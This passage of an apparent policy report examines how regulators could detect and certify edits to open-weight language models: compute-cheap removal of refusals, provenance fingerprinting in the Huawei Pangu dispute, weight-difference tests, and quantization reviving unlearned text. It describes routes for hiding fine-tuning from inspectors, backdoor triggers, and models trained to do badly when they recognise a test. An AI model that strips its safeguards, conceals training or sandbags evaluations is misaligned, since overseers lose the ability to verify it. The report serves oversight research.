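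This cut the share of harmful answers, averaged over the models and three safety tests, from 18.6% to 5.1% for models fine-tuned with adapters and from 9.2% to 1.5% for fully fine-tuned ones. The models kept most of their new skills. *LSSF* (2026) notes that safeguards are much easier to break than to build, and describes a refinement that adds back only a low-rank part of the safety vector.

The repair takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, or about 14 billion operations for this model. It uses about as much compute as a harmful edit, and both change the model's hash, so neither compute nor the hash shows whether an edit made the model safer or more dangerous.

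### Which rules would catch the edit

| Rule | Catches removal of safeguards? | Catches plain rounding? |
|---|---|---|
| Any change of weights | Yes | Yes |
| Gradient steps on the weights | Only if someone used fine-tuning | No |
| The draft treaty's compute thresholds | No | No |
| The European Commission's one-third criterion | No | No |
| A significant change in systemic risk | Possibly, for the most capable models | No |

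The any-change reading covers every such edit but does little to help a regulator find them. The 3,471 originals that 10a Labs identified amount to less than 1% of the number of models on Hugging Face that this reading would cover. New originals appear at a rate of 338 a month, which would add about 11 filings a day to the roughly 300 for ordinary conversions, and people who remove safeguards have the most reason not to file.

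An inspector who has both the original and the edited file can sometimes learn more. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) reports that the rank-one structure of a ROME edit can reveal which layer someone edited and what kind of fact the edit concerned. This helps only after someone has chosen which of hundreds of thousands of models to inspect.

Whether the capability reading covers these edits depends on how the inspector measures capability. If a test consists of harmful requests and refusals are scored as failures, removing the safeguards looks like a large gain. A multiple-choice test of the same knowledge might show no change. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports a similar split after two chat models were each blended with their base model. Scores for avoiding toxic text fell towards those of the base models, while scores on a test of hazardous knowledge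 stayed nearly flat, at 60% to 62% for the Qwen model.

That paper argues that such blending adds no new risk because the base model is already public. The argument is incomplete. A base model may be hard to use because it does not reliably follow instructions, so a chat model that has lost its safeguards can be more useful to a criminal.

The draft treaty's failure to cover these edits is not a serious flaw, because the treaty is meant to prevent superintelligence and a model that stops refusing requests is no closer to that. The gap matters much more in a rule meant to prevent misuse. Such a rule would do better to look at the outcome of an edit, as in the Commission's test of a significant change in systemic risk. That test does not strictly depend on added capability or on compute, so the Commission could in principle apply it to an edit that took a few seconds.

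It would rarely do so in practice. Under the AI Act, systemic risk comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models, but 41% of the records in 10a Labs' study are for models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. A small model without safeguards can help someone commit fraud even if its capabilities are far below those of the most advanced models. A rule against misuse would need a lower standard of harm and would have to allow legitimate uses, such as the cybersecurity research and police simulations of terrorist attacks that NPR mentions.

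### Where a rule could be enforced

Even a well-drafted test of outcomes faces the objection that nobody can police edits to open-weight models as they happen, because anyone can download the weights and change them at home. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* notes that people can modify these models without the original developer's oversight, and calls the technical methods for reducing the risk immature. Sokhansanj points out that governments have no single provider through which to enforce a policy. Fines based on turnover would mean little to the individuals who make these edits, most of whom have published only one such model, according to 10a Labs.

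The objection is right about the edit itself, but distribution is more concentrated. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies in that study, and the 20 most popular providers in Sokhansanj's data accounted for nearly 86% of downloads. Hosting sites could therefore make these models considerably harder to find by acting against a few accounts. Lin and colleagues found that Hugging Face had flagged only 16.5% of the models they identified. Removal would not affect files people had already downloaded, and 10a Labs found that copies survive under other accounts and on other sites after a takedown.

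The original developer can act before releasing the weights. If an edit that takes little compute can remove the safeguards, a safety evaluation of the intact model underestimates the risk of publishing it. A regulator could require developers to evaluate open-weight models on the assumption that users will remove the refusals. Developers could also leave dangerous material out of the pre-training data, because an edit that only stops a model from refusing cannot supply knowledge the model never had. The same update describes this as a more robust protection for open models.

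A weight-change test is more useful for models whose weights stay on a company's own servers, where an inspector can compare hashes to check that the version in use is the one that passed its safety evaluation. A mismatch would be a good reason to repeat the evaluation, though it would not prove that anyone had trained the model or removed its safeguards.

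## Telling compression and merging from hidden fine-tuning

A mismatched hash shows that a model's weights changed, but an inspector has to compare the weights to find out what changed them. This is often straightforward if the developer has declared the parent models and the operation. If the parents are in dispute, the inspector has to rely on statistical evidence, as in July 2025, when an anonymous group accused Huawei of building a model from a rival's.

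### The Pangu dispute

Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion parameters, on 30 June 2025. Four days later, a group calling itself HonestAGI posted a paper about it, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, on the code-sharing site GitHub. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) argued in the paper that Huawei had started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, a dense model, expanded it into a mixture of experts (a technique called upcycling) and trained it further, rather than training a model from scratch. Whether a model was trained from scratch would matter under the draft treaty on superintelligence, because its compute limit for training an existing model is a tenth of the limit for a new one.

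Their evidence was a statistical fingerprint. Each layer of these models has four tables of attention weights, known as Q, K, V and O. Yoon and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of the weights in each table, which gave four curves per model with one point per layer. They rescaled the curves to compare only their shapes, then measured how closely those of two models matched. For Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B, the correlations were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. Most other pairs among the 12 models they compared fell between 0.3 and 0.7. The fingerprint also persisted in models with a known history, including a Qwen mixture-of-experts model that Alibaba had upcycled from a dense one.

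The GitHub user sweetsky123 later presented similar matches in other parts of the two models in *LLM-Fingerprint*, a re-upload of HonestAGI's repository. These include the bias terms in the attention layers, which early Qwen generations used but most open models have dropped. zhangxinyue (2025) also reported that Huawei's published code contained a 2024 copyright notice from the Qwen team.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation on 5 July, saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* adds that the lab acknowledged drawing on other developers' open-source code. That could explain the copyright notice, because a company can reuse a rival's code for running a model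 and still train its own weights.

The fingerprint has serious weaknesses. It reduces a table of millions of weights to one number, and two curves can match closely just because both rise from the first layer to the last. For example, the lists (1, 2, 3, 4) and (2, 3, 5, 6) have a correlation of 0.99. Yoon and colleagues found correlations as high as 0.9 within the Qwen family, not far below the Pangu result, and gave no false-alarm rate.

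HonestAGI concedes in its repository that one or two matches could be coincidence but argues that Pangu has too many. That would be convincing if the matches were independent, but similar designs and training settings could produce several at once. HonestAGI also mentions messages, which it calls unverifiable, from people claiming to be whistleblowers at Huawei.

The evidence makes a connection plausible but doesn't prove it, and the dispute produced no independent finding. HonestAGI's original analysis disappeared from GitHub, The Decoder reported, although archived copies remain. A 2026 revision of *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) still lists Pangu Pro MoE among models "of unclear origin". Huawei could have provided much stronger evidence by publishing the model's initial random weights and checkpoints from the start of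 training. Shavit's proposed training transcripts would require such records.

### Checking a declared operation

An inspector who has the child model and its declared parents can check whether the declared operation accounts for every weight, so the inspector doesn't need a fingerprint.

Plain rounding should move each weight by at most half a step. Rounding the four weights (0.8, 0.1, 1.4, −0.3) to multiples of 0.5 gives (1.0, 0, 1.5, −0.5). The changes from the original weights are (0.2, −0.1, 0.1, −0.2), all within the limit of 0.25. If the developer's file contained 0.5 as its second weight, that weight would have moved by 0.4, so something other than plain rounding must have changed it.

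The differences should also have no pattern. An inspector can look for one with a singular value decomposition, which splits a table of differences into rank-one pieces and measures the strength of each. In a table with 4,096 rows and columns, random errors of typical size s produce a strongest piece of about

2 × √4,096 × s = 128s

A rank-one change that typically moves each weight by t has a strength of 4,096t. It stands out once t exceeds about s/32, even though an inspector could not distinguish it from rounding error in any single weight.

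For a merge, the inspector uses regression to find the proportions of the parents that come closest to the child:

remainder = child − (α × first parent + β × second parent)

The regression finds the α and β that minimize the sum of the squared remainders. If the developer only mixed the parents, the remainder is zero. The table shows this calculation for the two toy models from earlier, with weights (0.8, 0.1, 1.4, −0.3) and (0.6, 0.5, 1.2, 0.1).

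| What the developer did | Child's weights | Best-fitting proportions | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged the parents | (0.70, 0.30, 1.30, −0.10) | 0.50 and 0.50 | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| Averaged, then added (0.03, −0.08, 0.01, 0.10) | (0.73, 0.22, 1.31, 0.00) | 0.50 and 0.50 | (0.03, −0.08, 0.01, 0.10) |
| Averaged, then added (0, 0.2, 0, 0.1) | (0.70, 0.50, 1.30, 0.00) | 0.18 and 0.89 | (0.02, 0.04, −0.02, −0.04) |

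In the second row, the regression recovers the hidden update exactly. In the third, the update partly resembles the difference between the parents, so the regression accounts for most of it by changing the proportions, leaving a remainder only about a quarter as long as the update. The inspector can avoid this by requiring the developer to declare the proportions. Subtracting half of each parent from the third child then leaves the whole update.

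Hiding an update this way is much harder in a real model, where two mixing proportions have to account for billions of weights. Zhou and Rodolà used essentially the same regression to try to match a jointly trained model with a mixture of two others, and it left 63% of the update unexplained. The test would therefore have exposed that model if a developer had presented it as a merge.

Some merges with no hidden fine-tuning also leave a remainder. If the developer saved the result in bfloat16, rounding can change each weight by up to about 0.4%. A merge that uses different proportions in different layers needs a separate regression for each table of weights. The merging methods TIES and DARE discard some of the parents' changes, so the inspector has to repeat the declared recipe.

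A large remainder with a clear structure points to fine-tuning. The structure is clearest when the developer has added an adapter into the base weights. In a 4,096-by-4,096 table, a rank-16 adapter changes all 16.8 million weights, but the decomposition yields only 16 pieces with any strength. Ordinary fine-tuning spreads the change over more pieces, though a few strong ones often account for much of it.

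### Testing whether two models are related

These checks require the correct parent models. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) developed a way to test a suspected parent by checking whether two models started from independent random weights.

The method relies on the fact that the units within a layer can change places without affecting what the model does. If two models are unrelated, the order of the units in one has nothing to do with the order in the other. If one descends from the other, unit 1 should still resemble unit 1, and so on. The test has three steps:

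1. Pair each unit in a layer of one model with a similar unit in the same layer of the other, choosing the pairs that give the best overall match.
2. Measure how closely the pairing follows the original order, and calculate the probability (the p-value) of such close agreement between unrelated models.
3. Combine the p-values from all the layers.

Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs among 21 models with the same architecture as Llama 7B for signs that the models were related. The 69 related pairs all had p-values too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to represent. These pairs included Llemma, which had trained on 750 billion tokens after separating from Llama 2. The p-values for unrelated pairs were spread between 0 and 1, as expected. The researchers also trained two models on the same data from different random weights, and the test correctly found no sign of a relationship.

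The false-alarm rate matters when an inspector searches a large collection. Comparing one suspect with 3 million unrelated models at a threshold of 0.01 would produce about 30,000 false alarms. A threshold of 10⁻¹⁰ would almost certainly produce none, and the test would still easily detect all 69 related pairs.

A developer can defeat this version by shuffling the units after fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues designed a second test, based on two tables in each layer whose units must be shuffled together for the model to keep working. It pairs one model's units with the other's, separately for each table, and checks whether the two pairings agree. This test still detected the relationship when they retrained any one of a model's 32 feed-forward layers from scratch. Its p-values have no mathematical guarantee, but they behaved like genuine p-values on the 141 unrelated pairs.

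Zhang and Goldstein compare embedding tables, which hold a list of numbers for each token. They calculate the rotation that best aligns one model's table with the other's. For unrelated models the rotation is random, while for related ones it leaves most columns nearly in place or just reorders them. A score measures how close the rotation comes to a simple reordering, up to a maximum of n, the number of columns. The probability that unrelated models would reach a given score is at most about

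p = n! × exp(−score² / 2)

where n! allows for every possible order of the columns.

Zhang and Goldstein tested a case like the one HonestAGI suspected at Huawei, whose model splits text into different tokens from Qwen's. They discarded the embedding table of a small Qwen model, switched to another developer's tokens, and trained the model further with a new table that started at zero. The table has 896 columns, so the score has to exceed about 102 to be significant. After 1.64 billion tokens it was 94.5, too low to show a relationship. After 3.28 billion tokens it was 179.6 (a p-value of about 10⁻⁴⁷⁵⁰), because the rest of the network had caused the new table to align with the old one.

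They also compared their method with four others on LeaFBench, a benchmark of related and unrelated models.

| Method | What it compares | Accuracy | Related pairs found at a 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Responses of the gradients | 81.2% | 37.4% |
| REEF | Activations | 89.2% | 63.4% |
| HuRef | Products of weight tables | 99.2% | 94.3% |
| HonestAGI's fingerprint | Spread of the attention weights | 99.6% | 99.2% |
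| Zhang and Goldstein's method | Alignment of embedding tables | 100% | 100% |

HonestAGI's fingerprint did surprisingly well on the benchmark. But Zhang and Goldstein point out that the benchmark lacks some kinds of relationship between models, including pruning and upscaling, so the result is little evidence of how well the fingerprint works on a dense model expanded into a mixture of experts.

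Adding noise to the weights is a poor way to hide a model's relationship to another model. When Zhang and Goldstein added noise as large as the embedding weights, two models scored close to chance on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but the alignment score stayed above 99% of its maximum. They acknowledge that some more elaborate transformations could evade their method.

### Relationships visible in a model's answers

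An inspector who cannot obtain the weights can compare what the models write. In *LLM DNA*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave 305 models the same 600 prompts, used another model to turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compressed these lists into a short "DNA" for each model. A classifier then judged from the DNA whether two models were related. It was 92% to 93% accurate, depending on which model turned the answers into numbers, and 95% accurate when the prompts were made of random words.

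These figures come from a test on only about 33 pairs, a fifth of the 83 related and 83 random pairs in the dataset. In the 92% version, the classifier wrongly linked about 11% of the random pairs. At that rate, a search through all 46,360 possible pairs of the 305 models could produce around 5,000 false links, compared with 83 documented relationships. Some of the apparent errors may be real relationships that nobody had recorded, but the method is better suited to suggesting parent models than to proving a violation.

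How far a model's DNA moves also reveals little about how much training took place. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on mathematics problems and found that ten examples moved its DNA by 0.69, while 10,000 moved it by 0.80. Zhu and colleagues found that differences in output can also mislead about ancestry. The predictions of CodeLlama, which descends from Llama 2, differed more from Llama 2's than did those of the first Llama, which was trained independently.

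*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes tests that have a firmer statistical basis and use the order of the original model's training data. A developer who wanted to keep most of the data secret could disclose only the order of the Wikipedia articles in it. The tests require either a large amount of text from the suspect model or retraining several other models. They would be easier to apply to a declared training run, since the inspector might already have the order of the data.

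All these methods test whether models are related, not which operation produced them, so they do not separate a quantized copy from a fine-tuned model. Most also cannot distinguish a parent from a sibling. Zhu and colleagues' test, for example, gives a positive result for two models fine-tuned from the same ancestor. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, by Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, tries to reconstruct whole family trees. It groups models by the distance between their weights, then infers which came first from the number of unusually large weights, which changes fairly predictably during training. This could help an inspector who has a collection of related models but no reliable record of their order.

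### What the difference reveals about the training

If a remainder does come from fine-tuning, an inspector can work out part of what the model learned from the difference in weights. In the earlier Space Needle example, the changes to both rows of the table were multiples of the landmark's key. An inspector who knew nothing about the edit could recover the key from the difference and then look for text that produces it.

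Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) applied this idea to full-sized language models in *Watch the Weights*. They take the strongest rank-one components of the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and its base model's, then monitor the model for activations in those directions. Some of their test models had a backdoor, which switches off the safeguards when a prompt contains a hidden trigger phrase. The method stopped up to 100% of attempts to use the backdoor, with false alarms on fewer than 1.2% of ordinary inputs. It works without the trigger phrase or the training data.

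Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, instead compare the activations of the base model and the fine-tuned model. They run both models on the same text, which is unrelated to the fine-tuning, and subtract one set of activations from the other. If the model was fine-tuned on a narrow subject, the difference in the first few tokens already reflects that subject. Adding an amplified version of the difference to the model's activations made the model write text resembling its fine-tuning data.

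This could help an inspector distinguish a harmless customer-service model from one trained in a dangerous subject. But the traces are strongest when the training covers little else. Minder and colleagues found that mixing ordinary pre-training text into the fine-tuning data largely removed them, and a developer trying to hide the training could easily do that.

### How fine-tuning can escape the tests

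The half-step rule does not work for GPTQ, which compensates for rounding errors in a way that can move weights more than half a step and leaves a pattern that follows the calibration text. An inspector who applied the rule to calibrated quantization would therefore accuse honest developers. A better test is whether the quantized model reproduces its parent's layer outputs on the calibration text more closely than plain rounding would. GPTQ should pass this test, whereas fine-tuning towards different answers will usually push the outputs away from the parent's, though a small shift from fine-tuning may be hard to distinguish from the large errors that 2-bit or 3-bit quantization causes.

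Coarse rounding can also hide a small update, mainly when the inspector doesn't know the exact settings or calibration text. Suppose fine-tuning moves each weight by 1% of a quantization step before the developer rounds the model. Only about 1% of the weights, those already very close to a boundary between grid values, will round differently. In a model with 7 billion weights, that is still 70 million differences, and an inspector who can exactly repeat the rounding of the declared parent will find them all. If there are no differences, the rounding has erased the fine-tuning, and the released model is identical to one made without it.

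Reinforcement learning is harder to recognize by its structure. Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, found that it typically changes only 5% to 30% of a model's weights. The changes are nearly full-rank, so an inspector who looks for a few dominant components may find none. Exact checks still work, because if a developer presented such a model as a plain merge, hundreds of millions of weights in a 7-billion-parameter model would not match the declared proportions. But the pattern of mismatches would not prove that reinforcement learning caused them. TIES discards most of each parent's changes, so a TIES merge with an undeclared parent could leave a similar pattern.

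Weight-based tests do not cover distillation. A developer can train a new model from random weights on a larger model's answers, and the new model's weights will show no relationship to the larger model's. Zhu and colleagues count the two models as independent.

Incomplete records of a merge's ancestry can make an inspector suspect fine-tuning that never happened or miss fine-tuning that did. If a hobbyist merges three models but lists only two, the third leaves a structured remainder that looks like fine-tuning. A dishonest developer can hide fine-tuning by publishing the fine-tuned model under another name and declaring it as a parent of the merge. The regression then leaves no remainder, because every weight does come from the declared parents. Many public models would be suitable for this, since most of the Hugging Face records that Wei and colleagues collected have no usable link to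 a parent. An inspector who finds no remainder therefore has to run the same checks on each parent and its ancestors, until every branch ends in a declared training run.

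## Exempting transformations that preserve capability, and certifying them

A regulator who adopted a weight-change test could exempt operations such as rounding, so that nobody would have to report the roughly 300 conversions that appear on Hugging Face every day. The usual argument for such an exemption, or safe harbor, is that compressing a model cannot give it new abilities. That is nearly always true, but experiments have found an important exception, which is that compression can restore what a model had been made to forget.

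### Forgotten text that comes back

Developers sometimes want to remove something a model has learned, such as private or copyrighted text. Retraining the model without the text is usually too expensive, so they use unlearning, a short round of further training that makes the model worse at reproducing the text and is designed to preserve its other abilities.

In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied several unlearning methods to models that had learned BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels, then rounded the weights. With the methods that protected other abilities, the models kept on average 21% of the targeted material at full precision and 83% after 4-bit rounding. The table shows how closely models reproduced passages from the novels, on a scale from 0 to 100.

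| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 | – | 13.6 |
| Unlearned by treating the novels as bad answers | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| Unlearned by reversing the gradient steps | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| The same, without protecting other abilities | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The retrained model gained nothing from rounding, so rounding restores old knowledge and does not create any. The method in the last row withstood rounding only because it had damaged the model so badly that the model also scored zero on the related material it was supposed to keep. In tests on the news articles, GPTQ and AWQ restored about as much knowledge as plain rounding.

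### Why rounding can undo forgetting

Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that unlearning moves the weights by less than a rounding step. Suppose a weight is 0.312 and unlearning moves it to 0.335. On a 4-bit grid with steps of 0.1, both values round to 0.3, so the change disappears. An 8-bit grid has steps 16 times finer, so the two values round to 0.3125 and 0.3375.

In *QUAIL*, Mishra and Mehreen (2026) measured how much unlearning changed the weights of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. The average change was 0.00003, while the gap between adjacent 4-bit values was about 0.27, so more than 99.9% of the weights rounded to the same value before and after unlearning.

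This explanation is incomplete, because it also implies that rounding erases most light fine-tuning, when small changes spread over many weights normally survive. A weight that moves from 0.340 to 0.363 crosses the boundary at 0.35, so its rounded value rises from 0.3 to 0.4. If many weights each move up by 0.023, about 23% of them cross a boundary and their rounded values rise by 0.1, so the average change is still 0.023.

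*BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization* (Yuan and Yuan, 2026) traced much of the problem to the unlearning software. The program that Zhang and colleagues used stores the weights in bfloat16 after every gradient step. For a weight near 0.3, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.002 apart, so a step of 0.00001 rounds back to the old value, however often the program repeats it. Near 0.001, the values are close enough together that the same step changes the weight. Only about 17% of the weights changed, and nearly all of those were within 0.004 of zero, where coarse four-bit rounding erases most differences.

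Yuan and Yuan then changed only how the program stored the weights, rounding up or down at random so that small steps are preserved on average. In their fairest comparison, which stopped unlearning before it went too far, 4-bit rounding raised the score for reproducing news articles by 24.9 points with the old storage method and 2.1 points with the new one. With very coarse grids and no calibration data, the new method reduced the leak by only 30% to 50%, so better software does not remove the problem entirely.

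The effect has been strongest for memorized text. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) reports that 4-bit rounding raised one model's score on questions about the books from 2.1 to 30.3. On a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, a model that had undergone the same unlearning method stayed at 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Yuan and Yuan likewise found no serious return of knowledge about cyberattacks.

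Developers can also make forgetting more durable. Zhang and colleagues made larger updates to the parts of the network most relevant to the novels, and one model's score for reproducing them stayed at zero after 4-bit rounding. But another model treated this way scored zero on a test of factual knowledge. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) concentrates the change in an adapter. In *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) update only the layers that matter most for forgetting. With the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), a 4-bit model scored 5.8 for reproducing the news articles, compared with 20.1 for a model retrained without them.

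A developer can also build a model to behave differently once quantized. It is still reasonable not to count quantization as training, since it is meant to copy the parent model. But a safety evaluation of the full-precision model should not automatically cover the quantized one. Exempting quantization from reporting is a separate decision from exempting it from testing, and the case for exempting it from reporting is much stronger.

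### Listing the exempt operations

The simplest exemption lists the operations it covers. For example, Scher and colleagues could amend the definition of a training run in their draft treaty on superintelligence to exclude rounding weights, pruning them by size and averaging them in fixed proportions. This would take almost no effort to administer and would immediately free hobbyists from paperwork.

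A list of exempt operations excludes only those that developers openly call something else. Someone who fine-tunes a model and then rounds its weights can truthfully say that the last operation was rounding. Common names are also too broad. "Quantization" can include fine-tuning with simulated rounding, and researchers have used "merging" to build a digit classifier from random networks. A list of particular programs would soon be out of date.

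Each entry should therefore define a calculation. An entry for plain rounding could define each new weight as the nearest value on a grid computed from the parent's weights alone, and require the developer to identify the parent by its hash. Inspectors could then check the claim with the weight-difference tests. GPTQ would need its own entry, which would allow the calibration text to be used only for matching the parent's outputs.

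### Setting a compute ceiling

A regulator could instead exempt every change that uses less than a set amount of compute, whatever the developer calls it. Developers can estimate compute easily, and the rule wouldn't need updating for each new method.

A single compute ceiling is hard to set for models of all sizes. A ceiling of 10²⁰ FLOP would allow GPTQ on the largest open models, but it would also let someone fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model on 2.4 billion tokens. A ceiling per parameter works better. GPTQ on OPT-175B took less than 3 × 10⁷ FLOP per parameter, and AutoRound takes about 2 × 10⁷. A ceiling of 3 × 10⁷ would cover both while allowing ordinary training on only 5 million tokens.

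Even that limit would allow some dangerous changes. Editing a single fact in GPT-2 XL took about 2 × 10⁵ FLOP per parameter, far below the limit, and removing a model's refusals takes similarly little compute. Merges would easily stay under it. As with the draft treaty's thresholds, a developer could also split a long fine-tuning run into exempt pieces.

The European Commission's one-third rule works as a very generous ceiling of this kind for outside modifiers. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, a third of the original compute is 3 × 10¹³ FLOP per parameter, a million times more than compression requires. Three successive modifiers who each used 30% of the original compute would nearly double the total, and none would exceed the limit unless the Commission added their compute together.

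The European Commission can still find that a modification changed a model significantly even if it used less than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy" for capabilities, but uses it because providers can estimate it fairly easily. It says it may later take benchmarks into account when deciding which models count as general-purpose.

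### Re-running the recipe

For a stricter exemption, the developer would submit the parent's hash, the child's hash and the complete recipe: the program, its settings, any calibration text and any random seeds. A certifier would run the recipe on the parent, hash the result and compare that hash with the child's. Any hidden fine-tuning in that step would cause a mismatch, even if it changed only one bit.

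Researchers have studied the same problem for training. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) examines how a developer can prove that a model's weights came from a particular dataset. Repeating the whole run is the brute-force method, but it would take as much compute as the original, which is one reason Shavit's scheme repeats only selected segments.

Checking compression by repeating every conversion takes little compute. Quantizing OPT-175B with GPTQ took 4.2 hours on one chip. If each of the 300 daily conversions took that long, 53 chips could repeat them all.

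Getting exactly the same bits twice is difficult because computers round after nearly every addition, so the order of a sum affects its result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But 0.4 + 0.4 gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. AI chips split long sums into thousands of parts, and different chips combine them in different orders. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes other causes. Some chips round once when they multiply and add, while others round twice, and the same seed can produce different random numbers on different chips.

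This problem barely affects plain rounding and averaging, because each new weight depends on only a few numbers. The rule would only have to specify details such as when to round. GPTQ is more sensitive because it adds up products over about 262,000 tokens, and a difference in the last digit can push a weight across a rounding boundary. GPTQ then adjusts later weights differently, so an honest developer and an honest certifier could end up with different files.

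The certifier could accept small differences, but that leaves room for cheating. Allowing one weight in a thousand to differ would permit 7 million changes in a 7-billion-parameter model. Donaghy and colleagues similarly object that earlier proofs of training give only probabilistic assurance, so they could miss a few training examples, which can be enough to plant a backdoor.

Exact agreement is becoming more practical. Donaghy and colleagues trained a language model with 1.6 billion parameters so that anyone can repeat any step and get identical bits on NVIDIA chips, Apple chips or ordinary processors. The run ends in a single hash, and many volunteers can share the work of checking it. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that this approach takes 5.2 to 6.8 times as long as normal training. Even with that slowdown, repeating GPTQ on OPT-175B would take little more than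 a day.

Rhyner and colleagues found a faster method for training with 4-bit numbers. The order of a sum doesn't matter if nothing is rounded along the way, and sums of such short numbers usually need no rounding. Their software runs a quick check for rounding and exactly recalculates any sum that fails. Training an 8-billion-parameter model for 200 steps gave identical results on AMD and NVIDIA chips. In tests on AMD chips with larger inputs, the method made each step 12% to 60% slower.

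Certifiers may not need the developer's type of chip. *Hawkeye* (2026) describes a program that exactly reproduces an AI chip's matrix multiplications on an ordinary processor, if the certifier knows which chip the developer used. Some developers already want repeatable results for their own purposes. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), DeepSeek-V4's training system is deterministic end to end.

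Secrecy is a harder problem for closed models, because the certifier needs the parent's weights to repeat the operation. Scher and Thiergart discuss re-running work in a data centre that all sides trust, but call this "a tall order". For compression or a simple merge, a single secure server could be enough. That should be much easier to agree on, although the server would still have to hold the parent's weights, which are the company's most valuable file.

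Re-running also does not reveal work that the developer never declared. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would hash and timestamp all the data entering and leaving a data centre. The developer would later have to show that the declared work accounts for that traffic. Certifiers could use both methods, since the device would not check whether the declared work follows the rules.

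A matching hash proves only that the developer followed the declared recipe. The certifier would therefore approve rounding that restores a model's unlearned knowledge of Harry Potter, because the developer declared it. The rule also has to exclude recipes that replay an evolution strategy's seeds and scores.

### Testing before and after

A certifier could also ignore the process and test the parent and child on the same subjects, exempting the change if the child does no better. Such tests could catch the return of forgotten text or a merge that combines two skills. They would take more compute than the compression. A 70-billion-parameter model that answers 16,000 questions with 5,000 tokens each uses about 1.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, more than 300 times the amount needed to run 250,000 tokens of calibration text through the model.

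A developer who knows which abilities the tests cover can fine-tune the child for one they don't cover, or train it to do badly when it recognizes a test. The certifier can also miss a change by choosing the wrong baseline. If a model was trained to forget the Harry Potter novels and quantizing it brings them back, comparing the quantized model with the original won't reveal the problem, because the original knew the novels too. The certifier should compare the child with the version that passed the last safety evaluation.

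The table applies the four designs to five changes. Its compute ceiling is 3 × 10⁷ FLOP per parameter.

| Change | List of operations | Compute ceiling | Re-running the recipe | Tests before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rounding of an ordinary model | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Rounding that brings back forgotten text | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Not exempt if the tests cover that text |
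| Removing refusals, declared as rounding | Exempt | Exempt | Not exempt | Depends on how the tests score refusals |
| Fine-tuning on a billion tokens, declared as rounding | Exempt | Not exempt if inspectors can measure the compute | Not exempt | Not exempt if the tests cover the new skill |
| A merge that combines its parents' skills | Exempt if the list includes merging | Exempt | Exempt | Not exempt if the tests require both skills |

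### How many questions it takes to show no gain

Test scores vary by chance, and small tests can make "no gain" almost meaningless. Suppose the parent and child both answer 70% of questions correctly in the long run, and each takes a separate test of n questions. In 95% of cases, their scores will differ by no more than

margin = 1.96 × √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / n)

With 1,000 questions, the margin is about 4 percentage points, so two identical models could score 68% and 72%. Because the margin shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, reducing it to 1 point takes about 16 times as many, or roughly 16,000. Even then, a child model that was truly 1 point better would exceed the margin only half the time. The certifier would need about 33,000 questions to detect the difference 80% of the time.

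Giving both models the same questions reduces these numbers considerably. If both models get a question right, or both get it wrong, it contributes nothing to the difference between their scores. Only the share of questions on which exactly one of them is right, d, adds noise:

margin ≈ 1.96 × √(d / n)

If a rounded model and its parent disagree in this way on 10% of questions, 1,000 questions give a margin of about 2 points, and about 3,800 give a margin of 1 point. Two models that each scored 70% but made unrelated mistakes would disagree on 42% of questions, so a 1-point margin would again require 16,000 questions. Paired testing therefore helps most with compressed models, which tend to repeat their parents' mistakes, and less with merges.

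If a child is exempt whenever the test shows no statistically significant gain, developers will prefer short tests. With 50 questions for each model, the margin of error is 18 points, so a child that scored 15 points above its parent would be exempt. A better rule would set a largest acceptable gain, say 3 points, and require the measured gain plus the margin of error to be below it. In the paired test with 1,000 questions, a child that matched its parent's score would pass because its true gain is unlikely to be above 2 points, but one that scored 2 points higher would fail because its true gain could be 4 points.

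Running many tests makes a certifier more likely to reject a harmless copy. If it uses 20 independent tests and rejects a child that beats the 95% margin on any of them, a harmless copy has about a 40% chance of failing. The certifier can compensate by requiring a larger margin on each test, but then it needs more questions to detect the same gain.

### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" models

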